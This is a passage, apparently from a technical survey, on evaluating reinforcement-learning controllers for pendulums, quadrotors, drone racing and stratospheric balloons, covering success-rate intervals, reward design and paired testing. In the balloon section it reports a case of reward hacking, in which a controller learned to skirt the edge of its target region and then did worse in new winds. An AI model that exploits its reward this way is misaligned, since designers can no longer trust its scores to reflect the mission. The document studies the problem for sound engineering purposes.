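MC-PILCO's ten successes in ten acrobot trials look conclusive, but the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 69% to 100%. The lower end is the rate $p$ at which ten successes in a row would have a 2.5% chance:

$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.69.$$

MC-PILCO's approximate Wilson interval, given earlier, starts at 72%. AR-EAPO's eight successes give an exact interval of 44% to 97%, which overlaps heavily with MC-PILCO's. HistorySAC's single success gives 0.3% to 45%. Ten trials were therefore enough to separate HistorySAC from MC-PILCO, but not to tell whether MC-PILCO or AR-EAPO was more reliable.

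Raising the lower end to 95% would take 72 successes without a failure. At ten seconds each, these trials would take only 12 minutes on the pendulum, plus resets, but many robots need a person to reset the scene after every trial. Simulation allows far larger test sets, as in studies of high-altitude balloons, but can't include effects nobody has modelled.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that one controller is really better than another. One of their pancake controllers succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17. Starting by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, they calculated an 11% chance that the second was actually better. The same calculation gives an 11% chance that AR-EAPO is more reliable than MC-PILCO on the acrobot. Ten times as many pancake runs with the same percentages would have removed nearly all doubt, which is why they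 ask researchers to report counts as well as percentages.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also want reports to describe how a controller succeeds and fails. Two of their controllers placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first failed mainly because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes failed to put it on the tray. An engineer would need to fix different things in each. Successful runs can differ too. The same controller pushed a bowl into place within 4 seconds in one run, but hovered above the bowl and took 15 seconds in another. They also suggest measuring smoothness, which affects motor wear in flying robots.

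The acrobot scores hide a similar difference. AR-EAPO beat MC-PILCO on all five costs, but it failed twice. Its average score of 0.34 works out to about 0.43 per successful trial, compared with 0.36 for MC-PILCO. Someone who can try again after a failure might prefer AR-EAPO.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose a way to make such preferences explicit. They subtract a measure of spread from average performance:

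$$\text{LCB} = P - \alpha\sigma.$$

Here $P$ is the average return, $\sigma$ is the spread between runs of one frozen controller, and the user sets $\alpha$ to choose how heavily to weigh the spread. The paper's example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. Another robot with the same average return might cook a decent breakfast every day.

The researchers' preferred measure of spread, the median absolute deviation, misses the bad breakfasts in this example. It is the median distance of the runs from their own median. If 85% of breakfasts are equally good, most distances are zero, so the median distance is zero and the burnt eggs have no effect on $\sigma$. AR-EAPO's two failures in ten would have almost no effect either. The measure is designed to resist outliers, but in robotics the outliers may be crashes. The standard deviation, which the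 researchers also tried, would take them into account.

### Choosing a saved controller with little robot time

Small test samples are more likely to mislead a team that has many saved controllers to choose from. If 20 controllers each succeed 70% of the time and the team gives each one five trials, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds in all five by luck.

In one of Lange and colleagues' cart-pole training runs, the version saved after 74 episodes had the lowest cost in its single test and stabilised the pole in 59 steps. They then tested five promising versions five more times, for up to four minutes each, from random starting positions. Version 74 needed 76 steps on average and had an average balancing error of 1.68°, while version 134 needed 71 steps and had an error of 1.24°. Version 105 had looked fine in its first test but dropped the pole in several of the new ones.

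The first tests also favoured early versions. Each test began where training had left the cart, after a pause while the software updated the network. Early in training the pause was short, so the pole might still be swinging, which made the swing-up easier. Later pauses were long enough for the pole to come to rest. The training episodes could not replace the tests, because one action in every 20 was random. That was enough to make the pole fall regularly, even with controllers that otherwise balanced it for minutes.

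Robot time was much scarcer in the REAL-I Challenge, a contest for two-armed humanoid robots. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team could test on a real robot only a few times a day. The controllers learned from human demonstrations and had no training reward, but their developers still had to choose which saved version to submit. Simulation was a poor guide here too. Among the six teams in the published results, the two with the highest simulation scores, 18.8 and 18.5 out of 20, had the lowest scores in the on-site final, 17.6 and 19.4 out of 50. The team with the lowest simulation score, 7.3, came third on site with 30.8. The simulated and physical tasks were different, so these results don't measure the sim-to-real gap alone.

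The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, chose which saved versions of its models to submit without running the robot. It removed the shortest and longest 5% of the on-site demonstrations from training because many contained hesitation or failed attempts. It then used the removed demonstrations as a test set and submitted the version whose predicted actions came closest to the demonstrated ones. The team found that this helped it notice when a model had begun to memorise the small data set, although prediction error doesn't measure whether a robot will recover from its own mistakes. NUS-CLEAR scored 34.3 on site. RCL-Lab, which couldn't test on a robot of its own, submitted the last saved version for each task and scored 33.0. The two teams used different models and training methods, so the small gap doesn't show whether NUS-CLEAR's selection method helped.

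## Quadrotors: smooth flight, power use and lap times

Quadrotors are small four-propeller aircraft that steer by changing the speed of each motor. One learned quadrotor controller steered accurately but overheated its motors, because its reward included only a small penalty for rapid changes in motor commands. In drone racing, by contrast, learned controllers have beaten conventional ones, partly because their reward more closely matched the mission.

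### Accurate steering, overheated motors

When a pilot moves the sticks of a racing drone, the radio sends desired rotation rates for roll, pitch and yaw. An onboard attitude controller compares these rates with the gyroscope readings and sets the four motors. Most drones use a PID controller for this, a short formula that combines the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

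Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, tried to fix Neuroflight, an earlier learned system from their research group. Neuroflight's controllers flew accurately and smoothly in simulation, but only one of dozens could fly the real drone, and it switched the motors so rapidly that they overheated.

Neuroflight's reward was a sum of five terms, including a penalty for changing the motor commands and a bonus for accurate steering. If $y_t^{(i)}$ is the command to motor $i$ at step $t$, from 0 to 1, these were

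$$\text{penalty} = 100\,\max_i\big|y_t^{(i)} - y_{t-1}^{(i)}\big|, \qquad \text{bonus} = 1000\Big(1 - \tfrac14\sum_i y_t^{(i)}\Big).$$

The controller received the bonus only while its tracking error, the difference between the desired and actual rotation, was below a set limit. The drone needs about 34% power to hover, which gives a bonus of 660 per step. Changing a motor's command by 20 percentage points at every step reduces the reward by 20 per step, or 3% of the bonus. That much switching increases the total reward if it keeps the error within the limit for an extra 3% of the time. Even a swing from almost no power to full power reduces the reward by only 100.

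Another term rewarded reductions in tracking error since the previous step. It has the potential form described earlier, so its contributions largely cancel over a run. The last two terms penalised stopped motors and commands above full power, with a coefficient of a billion. Mysore and colleagues argue that terms on such different scales interfere with each other, and that the reward was tuned too closely to one simulator and one network.

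Their new reward has three parts, each between 0 and 1. The first, $r_s$, falls from 1 to 0 as the tracking error rises to 300 degrees per second. The second, $r_u$, is highest when every motor runs at 34% power. The third, $r_c$, falls as the motor commands change more between steps. The reward is their geometric mean:

$$r = (r_s\, r_u\, r_c)^{1/3}.$$

Multiplying the reward terms keeps the whole reward low if any one of them is near zero, whereas adding them lets a large tracking bonus make up for rough motor commands. Under the new formula, changing all four commands by one percentage point per step lowers the reward as much as a tracking error of 3 degrees per second.

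| Controller | Tracking error, simulation (degrees/s) | Tracking error, flight (degrees/s) | Current in flight (amps) | Main oscillation of motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID, tuned separately for each setting | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 | – |
| Neuroflight, best controller | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 | about 330 Hz |
| New system, average | 6.75 | 4.20 | 5.86 | about 130 Hz |

Tracking error does not reveal Neuroflight's problem. In flight, its error was within 4% of the PID controller's, but Neuroflight drew nearly three times the current. It drew almost four times as much as the new controllers, so a battery that lasts twelve minutes with them would last about three with Neuroflight. The new controllers' oscillations were also slower and much weaker.

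The improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Mysore and colleagues made two other changes. They gave the controller its previous motor commands as an input, which provided the information needed to identify large changes in those commands. They also changed the commands the controller had to follow in training, from occasional sudden ones to constantly varying ones that resembled a pilot's. The flight comparison is also limited, because only one Neuroflight controller could fly and the team had to cut its tests short to protect the motors. But every controller they trained with the new system could fly the drone, and training took 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

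Controllers trained with the new reward tended to favour yaw at the expense of roll and pitch, and a large yaw command sometimes jolted the aircraft. The team deliberately stopped training after about a million steps because controllers that trained for longer did better in simulation but often flew worse, with noisier motor commands. The team gives no figures for this, but it suggests that choosing the controller that performed best in simulation would have been a mistake.

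### One cost function, several rankings

Mysore and colleagues compared controllers trained on different rewards, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compares four learning algorithms and a classical controller, all given the same objective. Their longer version, published in 2026 under the same title, has the same quadrotor results.

The classical controller was a linear quadratic integral (LQI) controller. Given a linear model of the machine, LQI calculates the feedback that minimises a cost, summed over time, of

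$$x^\top Q x + u^\top R u.$$

Here $x$ contains the state of the machine and its accumulated error, and $u$ is the control command. With the weights that Agyei and colleagues chose, the cost is ten times the sum of the squared states plus the squared command. The learning algorithms received the negative of this cost as their reward. DDPG, TD3 and PPO learn a controller directly, while TD-MPC2 also learns a model and plans with it.

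The test aircraft was a Crazyflie, a quadrotor weighing 27 grams. The controllers managed only its height, taking it to 0.5 m, then 1 m, then back to 0.5 m. The table gives each result in simulation, then on the real aircraft. Overshoot is how far the aircraft goes past its target, as a percentage. Settling time is how long the aircraft takes to get close to the target and stay there. The last column is the sum of the changes in the control command, so a lower number means smoother control.

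| Controller | Overshoot (%) | Settling time (s) | Squared error | Command changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 17.0 → 30.0 | 4.9 → 3.6 | 0.83 → 1.60 | 6.92 → 18.0 |
| DDPG | 33.2 → 28.7 | 2.9 → 3.5 | 1.18 → 2.06 | 6.90 → 8.0 |
| TD3 | 37.5 → 21.7 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 1.20 → 1.80 | 7.37 → 6.4 |
| PPO | 49.9 → 24.4 | 4.1 → 4.3 | 2.32 → 2.00 | 3.98 → 4.3 |
| TD-MPC2 | 42.6 → 22.9 | 3.3 → 4.0 | 1.52 → 2.30 | 4.37 → 4.0 |

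The best controller depends on the metric. In simulation, LQI had the lowest squared error and overshoot but took the longest to settle. TD3 settled fastest but had the roughest commands. PPO had the largest error and overshoot but the smoothest commands. (Agyei and colleagues describe LQI as the smoothest in simulation, but their own figures put both PPO and TD-MPC2 well ahead of it.)

Some rankings also changed on the real aircraft. LQI had the lowest overshoot in simulation but the highest in flight, and seven of the ten pairs of controllers swapped places on that metric. LQI still had the lowest squared error, but its commands changed more than four times as much as TD-MPC2's. TD3 settled fastest both in simulation and in flight. None of the controllers left the kind of steady-state error that Engel and Babuška found, probably because the cost included accumulated error.

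The study gives no returns for the quadrotor, so it can't show whether the controller with the highest return did worst on some metric. But LQI calculates the lowest-cost controller for a linear model, and the simulated quadrotor was linear. So although TD3 settled in about half the time, it probably didn't beat LQI on the shared cost. It had reached a different compromise, perhaps because it was under-optimised, and someone who cares most about settling time would prefer it.

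The results don't show how much these numbers would vary from flight to flight. According to the 2026 version, the results for each algorithm come from whichever of five training runs had the highest average return, so a typical run might do worse. That version also includes a harder simulated test on an underwater vehicle, with rudder limits and dynamics that were missing from the model. LQI became unstable, while all four learned controllers stayed stable without having trained for those conditions.

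Agyei and colleagues conclude in the 2025 version that small improvements in training reward may bring no meaningful benefit in practice. They also found that learned controllers did not do much better than simple feedback on ordinary control tasks. They see more promise in problems that are hard to model or require higher-level decisions.

### Following a plan or making progress

Drone racing is a harder control problem with a simpler goal, which is to fly through a series of gates in order as fast as possible. Conventional systems plan a route and then follow it. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared two such systems with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

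The first system, trajectory tracking, spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight for a model of the drone. The result specifies where the drone should be at every moment. During the race, model predictive control minimises the cost

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \|x_k - x_{\text{ref},k}\|_Q + \|u_k - u_{\text{ref},k}\|_R,$$

which measures how far the drone's state $x_k$ and commands $u_k$ are from the planned ones over the next $N$ steps. The second system, contouring control, follows a path without a timetable. It maximises distance travelled along the path and subtracts a penalty for straying from it.

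The learned controller has no planned path. At each step, it receives

$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The first two terms give the number of metres by which the drone has moved closer to the gate. Moving away subtracts the same amount, so flying in circles earns nothing, unlike in the bicycle experiment. A collision costs 10 and finishing earns 10.

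Song and colleagues tested the systems in the simple simulator used for planning and training, in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. Each simulated test used 50 random starting positions.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator: average lap | 4.92 s | 5.03 s | 5.14 s |
| Simple simulator: success | 44% | 76% | 100% |
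| Realistic simulator: average lap | – | 5.34 s | 5.26 s |
| Realistic simulator: success | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone: average lap | – | 5.54 s | 5.35 s |
| Real drone: success | 0% | 50% | 85% |

The learned controller would have ranked last in the simple simulator on lap time alone. Trajectory tracking was 0.22 seconds faster but failed on more than half of its runs, because even this test included delays and random changes in thrust and drag.

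The fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind has no spare thrust to catch up. The tracking cost still pulls it towards where it should be by then, even if that means cutting a corner and hitting a gate. The progress reward has no timetable, so a drone that the air has pushed off course earns reward for flying to the next gate from wherever it is.

### Separating the objective from the optimiser

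The learned controller might have won because reinforcement learning is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. Song and colleagues tested these explanations separately.

Reinforcement learning and model predictive control were first compared using the same tracking cost. Reinforcement learning tracked the plan less accurately in both simulators, so it was no better as an optimiser. Both methods got worse with realistic aerodynamics.

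Two controllers learned with the same algorithm, one trained on tracking and the other on progress, without randomised physics. Both flew well in the simple simulator. With realistic aerodynamics, the controller trained on progress still passed every gate, while the one trained on tracking failed. The controller trained on progress had also left more room between the drone and the edges of the gates.

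To see why, the researchers compared the values each objective assigned to positions just before a gate. The tracking objective gave high values to positions near the planned one and low values elsewhere. The progress objective gave high values to positions from which the drone could pass safely and low values to those near the gate's edge. Progress through the gates is closer to what wins a race than distance from the plan, which is a component-level proxy that depends on the plan being right.

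The experiment didn't include optimal control that maximises gate progress because, according to Song and colleagues, classical methods can't optimise this objective. So reinforcement learning still deserves some of the credit, because it can use the better objective.

The planned flight also left no thrust in reserve. In earlier work, trajectory tracking had a 100% success rate and a lap time of 6.12 seconds when the plan used less thrust than the drone could produce. A cautious version of contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds. These versions are fairer examples of what an engineer would fly. The learned controller was still faster, at 5.35 seconds, but it didn't complete every run.

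An 85% success rate is low for a race of several laps. If each lap had an independent 15% chance of failure, only 61% of three-lap races would be completed without a failure. The team's controller later completed all 15 laps in five three-lap flights on a more powerful drone, at up to 108 km/h. If the laps are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the per-lap success rate in those flights has a lower bound of 78%.

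Song and colleagues also held time trials against three professional pilots, including two international champions, who had a week to practise. The learned controller set the best lap times and was more consistent than the pilots. It had a big advantage because cameras around the arena measured the drone's position almost perfectly, while the pilots relied on video from their drones.

### Swift against three champions

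*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) removed that advantage. Their system, Swift, used only a camera and motion sensors on the drone. One part of the software estimated the drone's position from these, and a learned controller chose the thrust and rotation. Its reward was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} + r_t^{\text{perc}} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}.$$

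The terms do the following:

- $r^{\text{prog}}$ rewards progress towards the next gate.
- $r^{\text{perc}}$ rewards pointing the camera at the next gate, which helps the software work out where the drone is.
- $r^{\text{cmd}}$ encourages gentle rotation and smooth commands.
- $r^{\text{crash}}$ is 5 if the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted area, which also ends the training run.

The camera term is a shaping reward, and Swift could still turn the camera away when this was worthwhile. In some manoeuvres, human pilots turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did.

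The progress reward alone did not make a controller robust. In simulation, an earlier learned racing controller could fly the track under ideal conditions but could not complete a lap when the aerodynamics or position estimates differed from training. Song and colleagues' controller had coped with a similar change in aerodynamics, so other details of training evidently matter. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, added the measured errors to their simulator and trained Swift further. Swift then completed the track in every simulated setting.

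Swift raced the same three pilots on a 75 m track with seven gates. The first to finish three laps won.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also recorded the fastest race, half a second faster than the best human time. But its 60% win rate has a Wilson interval of 41% to 77%, so these races don't show that it would beat the pilots more often than not.

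Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower. Human pilots sometimes slowed down when they had a clear lead, to reduce the risk of crashing. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew the same way whether ahead or behind. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it may therefore have taken too much risk when leading and too little when trailing. The pilots could also keep racing after a crash if their drone still worked, but Swift had never trained to recover from one.

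### How a progress reward prices a crash

A progress reward doesn't directly measure the chance of finishing a race, or of finishing ahead of an opponent. It also doesn't explicitly reward speed. Over a completed lap, progress adds up to roughly the length of the course, however long the lap takes. Flying faster increases the total reward only because the drone covers more distance in a training run of fixed length, or because discounting makes early progress worth more.

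The discount factor therefore helps determine how much crash risk a gain in speed is worth. In a made-up example, two drones fly a 225 m race. The fast one flies at 14 m/s and crashes in 30% of races, and the careful one flies at 13 m/s and crashes in 5%. Each metre of progress adds 1 to the reward and a crash subtracts 10, as in Song and colleagues' reward. For simplicity, a crash is equally likely at any moment, training runs have no time limit, and there is no penalty for rotation or bonus for finishing.

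If $v$ is the speed, $h$ is the crash risk per second and $H$ is the discounting horizon in seconds, the expected return is approximately

$$J_R = \frac{v - 10h}{1/H + h}.$$

The crash risk is about 0.022 per second for the fast drone and 0.003 for the careful one. At 100 decisions a second, discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 give horizons of 1 and 10 seconds.

| | Fast drone | Careful drone |
|---|---|---|
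| Time for a completed race | 16.1 s | 17.3 s |
| Races completed | 70% | 95% |
| Return, discount factor 0.99 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Return, discount factor 0.999 | 113 | 126 |

The fast drone earns more reward with the shorter horizon, but the careful drone earns more with the longer one because a crash then forfeits much more future progress. The ranking switches at a horizon of about 3.3 seconds, even though the race and the reward are the same.

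The best discount factor depends on the opponent. The careful drone wins 95% of races against an opponent who always finishes in 18 seconds, but none against one who always takes 17 seconds. The fast drone wins 70% in both cases. To choose correctly between the two flying styles, a controller would need information about the opponent and training on a reward for winning. Otherwise, a designer would have to choose between several controllers before the race.

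### Racing in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, a learned controller from Delft University of Technology won a race against human pilots at an event run by outside organisers in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the system and the competition. The indoor track had 11 gates with openings 1.5 m wide, and each drone had to complete two laps without an external positioning system. MonoRace won the individual time trial for AI teams, then a three-round knockout tournament of head-to-head races that included human pilots.

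The competition tested MonoRace under less familiar conditions than Swift had faced. *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* explains that the organisers supplied the drones, which had only one forward-facing camera. The three champions MonoRace beat were former winners of the Drone Champions League. MonoRace reached 100 km/h, according to the Chinese newspaper report *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026). MonoRace's neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, without the conventional attitude controller that Swift used.

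A rival entry at the same event planned its flights. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the time trial for AI teams and podium finishes in several categories. MonoRace reached 95.8 km/h on the track, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. The difference in speed fits Song and colleagues' argument but is weak evidence for it, because the teams also used different methods to locate their drones.

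Using a single camera, learned pilots can now beat former world champions on a drone and track that someone else provides. This is a clear advance on Swift's results, though a short knockout tournament gives little evidence of how often they would win. Even three wins out of three give an exact 95% confidence interval for the win rate that starts at 29%. Competition among autonomous drones has also grown. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a more recent contest in the United States that drew thousands of teams, with identical one-camera drones and no human pilots.

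MonoRace did less well when it shared the track with three other autonomous drones. It flew more than twice as fast as the slowest of them but finished third. Its developers say this was because it could not avoid collisions.

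## Balloons that hold their position: reward against time on station

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew helium balloons in the stratosphere to bring internet access to remote areas until it closed in 2021. The balloons had to stay near one place for weeks. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained to hold them in position. Its reward was close to the mission metric, time on station. A later comparison suggests that the controller scored lower on this reward than was possible.

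### Steering by changing altitude

A Loon balloon has no propellers, so it drifts with the wind. Winds at different heights often blow in different directions, so the balloon steers by rising or sinking into a useful one. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google released in 2022, the balloon sinks when a pump adds air, because this makes the gas inside denser on average. Letting air out makes it rise and takes almost no energy. Solar panels power the pump by day. At night the pump and the communications equipment share a battery, so the controller can't keep searching for better winds.

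*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) defines the mission metric as the share of time the balloon spends within 50 km of a ground station. One percentage point equals 14.4 minutes a day.

Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write out the part of Loon's reward that depends on distance. With $d$ as the horizontal distance in kilometres, it is

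$$r(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < 50 \\ 0.4 \times 2^{-(d-50)/\tau} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward drops from 1 to 0.4 at the edge of the region and then halves every $\tau$ kilometres. Another term discourages unsafe use of power.

Inside the radius, this reward matches the metric. Outside, the metric is zero everywhere, so training on it alone would not reward a controller for moving a balloon from 200 km away to 100 km away. The decaying part is a shaping reward that does, but it can favor a controller that spends less time on station. Suppose one controller keeps the balloon on station 40% of the time and very far away otherwise, while another keeps it on station 10% of the time and just outside the radius otherwise. Ignoring power, the first earns about 0.40 per step and the second earns 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.46. The drop in reward at the edge makes such reversals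 less likely. Without it, the second controller would earn almost 1 per step.

### Loon's learned controller in simulation and in flight

Loon already had a good controller, StationSeeker, which its engineers had tuned by hand for years. The learned controller was trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours, in historical winds with random errors added.

According to the trade publication AI Business, Bellemare and colleagues' paper reports that StationSeeker averaged 40.5% of time on station and the learned controller 55.1%, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. Both averages probably come from simulation, although Schuler and colleagues cite the 55% as a flight result. Loon held its main flight test at a place where StationSeeker was known to perform superbly, so 40.5% seems too low to be its average from that test.

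*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes the flights. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped to build StationSeeker. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with each controller, close together, above Peru. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. In a later 39-day test over the Pacific, a newer version, Perciatelli44, flew a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 hours in total. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power, which left more for the internet equipment.

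Three thousand hours amounts to only about three balloons in the air at a time, in one region and one season. Osprey, in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, writes that disturbances from higher latitudes probably made the winds more favourable during the test, and that the system might struggle elsewhere. Favourable winds would have helped StationSeeker too, so they don't explain why Perciatelli44 did better.

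StationSeeker headed straight for the station, often overshot and had to turn back. Perciatelli44 approached the station less often and mostly tried to stay in the region with as little effort as possible. This is expected from its reward, which gives nothing extra for reaching the centre and discourages heavy use of the pump.

### Skirting the edge of the region

The same flat reward may have caused trouble for a cheaper kind of balloon. Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, simulated latex balloons, which rise by dropping sand and sink by venting helium. They can't replace either one in flight. The researchers trained one controller on a Loon-style reward and another on a reward that rises towards the centre:

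$$r(d) = \frac{1 - \tanh(d/20 - 3)}{2} \quad \text{for } d < 50.$$

| Distance from station | Loon-style reward | Rising reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1 | 1.00 |
| 25 km | 1 | 0.97 |
| 40 km | 1 | 0.88 |
| Just inside 50 km | 1 | 0.73 |
| Just outside 50 km | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Most of the change is in the outer part of the region, so the new reward mainly encourages the balloon to stay away from the edge.

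Both controllers levelled off at about 45 steps in the region per training run. Saunders and colleagues trained them on winds from November to January, then tested them on winds from February 2023.

| Test on February winds | Loon-style reward | Rising reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps in the region | 14.11 | 23.20 |
| Share of flights that reached the region | 29% | 49% |

Saunders and colleagues found that the first controller had learned to fly around the region's boundary. The region is 100 km across and half its circumference is 157 km, so a balloon drifting at 5 metres per second could stay inside for 8.7 hours by following the edge, but only 5.6 hours by crossing the middle. But following the edge leaves no margin for an unexpected wind.

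They call this reward hacking. The case is unusual because the mission metric is time in the region, and a balloon that successfully follows the edge does well on it. But the strategy worked less well in new winds than in the training winds. The rising reward matches the metric less closely than the Loon-style reward does, since it gives a smaller reward for some steps that the metric counts in full, yet it produced the better test result.

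Dividing each average by the share of flights that reached the region suggests that those flights stayed for about 49 steps with the first controller and 47 with the second, so nearly all of the gap came from flights that never arrived. One plausible reason is that a balloon aimed at the centre can drift almost 50 km off its line and still enter the region, while one aimed at the edge may miss after a small error. But the rising reward also did better when the researchers searched for the best launch place and time on each February day. The best flights averaged about 87 steps with the rising reward and 68 with the Loon-style one. The best launch site was often outside the region.

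Greaves and Castro give a contrary example, in which flying near the edge helps. StationSeeker heads for the centre and the wind pushes it out of range, while Perciatelli44 stays in range longer by keeping near the edge. This may suit Loon's balloons better than latex ones, because Loon's can recharge and try again, whereas a latex balloon may have used up its sand or helium by then.

Saunders and colleagues trained only one controller per reward, so the difference could partly be luck in training. Schuler and colleagues offer some independent support. They tested Loon's reward and two variants on simulated solar-heated balloons. A variant that gave a reward of 2 within 25 km of the station and 1 from there to 50 km did best, but they give no figures for the comparison.

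Testing the latex-balloon controllers only in February is another weakness. Schuler and colleagues ran one frozen controller through 5,000 simulated flights in each of four months, and it spent 20% of the time on station in January, 39% in April, 31% in October and 51% in July. Even these averages seem to exclude forecasts with no opposing winds, which made up 73% of October's forecasts and 9% of July's. Both latex-balloon controllers flew in the same winds, so the weather doesn't explain the gap between them. But it could explain much of the fall from 45 steps to 14 and 23, and the gap might be different in July.

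### Testing controllers in the same winds

Differences in weather make percentages from separate studies almost impossible to compare. Loon's learned controller averages 55% in AI Business's account, but a later study measured 32% for Perciatelli44 in the Balloon Learning Environment. The simulator lets researchers avoid this problem by testing every controller on the same numbered seeds, each of which fixes the balloon's starting state and the winds. Balloon Learning Environment's *Getting Started* describes a set of 100 seeds, which takes about three hours on one graphics processor, and a set of 10,000, which can take 300 hours.

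Pairing the conditions makes a comparison more precise because some winds are hard for every controller. If $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the spreads of two controllers' scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on the same seeds, the variance of the difference on one seed is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

With separate winds for each controller, $\rho$ is zero. With shared winds it is usually positive, so the last term makes the variance smaller.

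*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Perciatelli44 with a planner, which works out its actions during the flight, on the 10,000 seeds. The paper's confidence intervals imply that time on station varies between flights with a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points for the planner and 31 for Perciatelli44. If each controller flew 100 times in its own set of winds, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8.8 points, more than the measured difference of 7.7 points. If both flew in the same winds and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the margin would be about 4 points.

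Their results on a smaller set of seeds show the benefit.

| Time on station | Planner | Perciatelli44 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 seeds | 37.10% | 29.55% | 7.55 points |
| All 10,000 seeds | 39.43% | 31.78% | 7.65 points |

The first thousand seeds were harder for both controllers than the full ten thousand, but the gap between the controllers was nearly the same. Testing the planner on the first thousand and Perciatelli44 on all ten thousand would have underestimated the planner's lead by almost a third.

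Shared seeds are no longer held-out conditions once researchers use them to tune a controller. Pasetsky and colleagues compared planner settings on the first thousand seeds, which are also part of the final test. The overlap made no visible difference here. Without those seeds, the planner still leads by 7.7 points, 39.7% to 32.0%.

### A planner that earned more of the learned controller's reward

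Bellemare and colleagues wrote that forecast errors, sparse wind measurements and the need for quick decisions ruled out conventional control. Pasetsky and colleagues tested that belief with model predictive control, the replanning method that won the third and fourth pendulum contests. Every 72 minutes, their planner simulates the next 12 hours under about a hundred rough plans. It takes the one with the lowest cost and improves it step by step, by calculating how a small change in each pump command would affect the total cost. The cost at each step is

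$$c = x^2 + y^2 + 2500\,p,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the balloon's horizontal distances from the station in kilometres, along two axes. The power penalty $p$ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the battery falls through 10% of its capacity, so an almost empty battery costs as much as being 50 km away.

This cost differs from both Loon's reward and the mission metric. Drifting from 10 km to 40 km adds 1,500 to it, though the balloon is on station at both distances. The researchers chose it because it changes smoothly. The share of time within 50 km changes only when the balloon crosses that boundary, so it gives the planner no information about how to improve a plan.

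Each simulated flight lasted two days, or 960 steps of three minutes. The table gives averages over the 10,000 flights. The reward is Loon's, summed over each flight. A power violation occurs when the battery falls below 2.5% and the simulator blocks the pump until the charge is back above 5%.

| Measure | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 513 | 426 |
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
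| Power violations | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.0011 s |

The planner spent about 1.8 more hours a day on station. It also earned 87 more points of reward, although it was minimising a different quantity. If we ignore the power term, about 73 of those points come from the extra steps inside the radius, which are worth 1 each. The rest must come from staying closer when outside the radius or from using power more safely.

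Both controllers used the same wind forecast for the column of air at the balloon's position, corrected with measurements from the flight. The planner's one advantage was that it could calculate with the simulator's own physics. That doesn't seem to explain its lead, because a version with much cruder balloon physics still spent more time on station than Perciatelli44.

Planners aren't always better, however. Another planning method, which averages many randomly varied plans, used the same cost function and reached only 30.1% on the first thousand seeds, about the same as Perciatelli44. Of those flights, 92 ended early because the pressure in the balloon rose too high.

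### Telling a wrong reward from under-optimisation

When a learned controller does badly, its designer needs to know whether to change the reward or the training. Pasetsky and colleagues argue that the reward can't explain why Perciatelli44 did worse than the planner, because the planner scored higher on both that reward and time on station. The same reasoning works for any robot if the designer has a second controller to compare and scores both on return and the system metric in the same test conditions.

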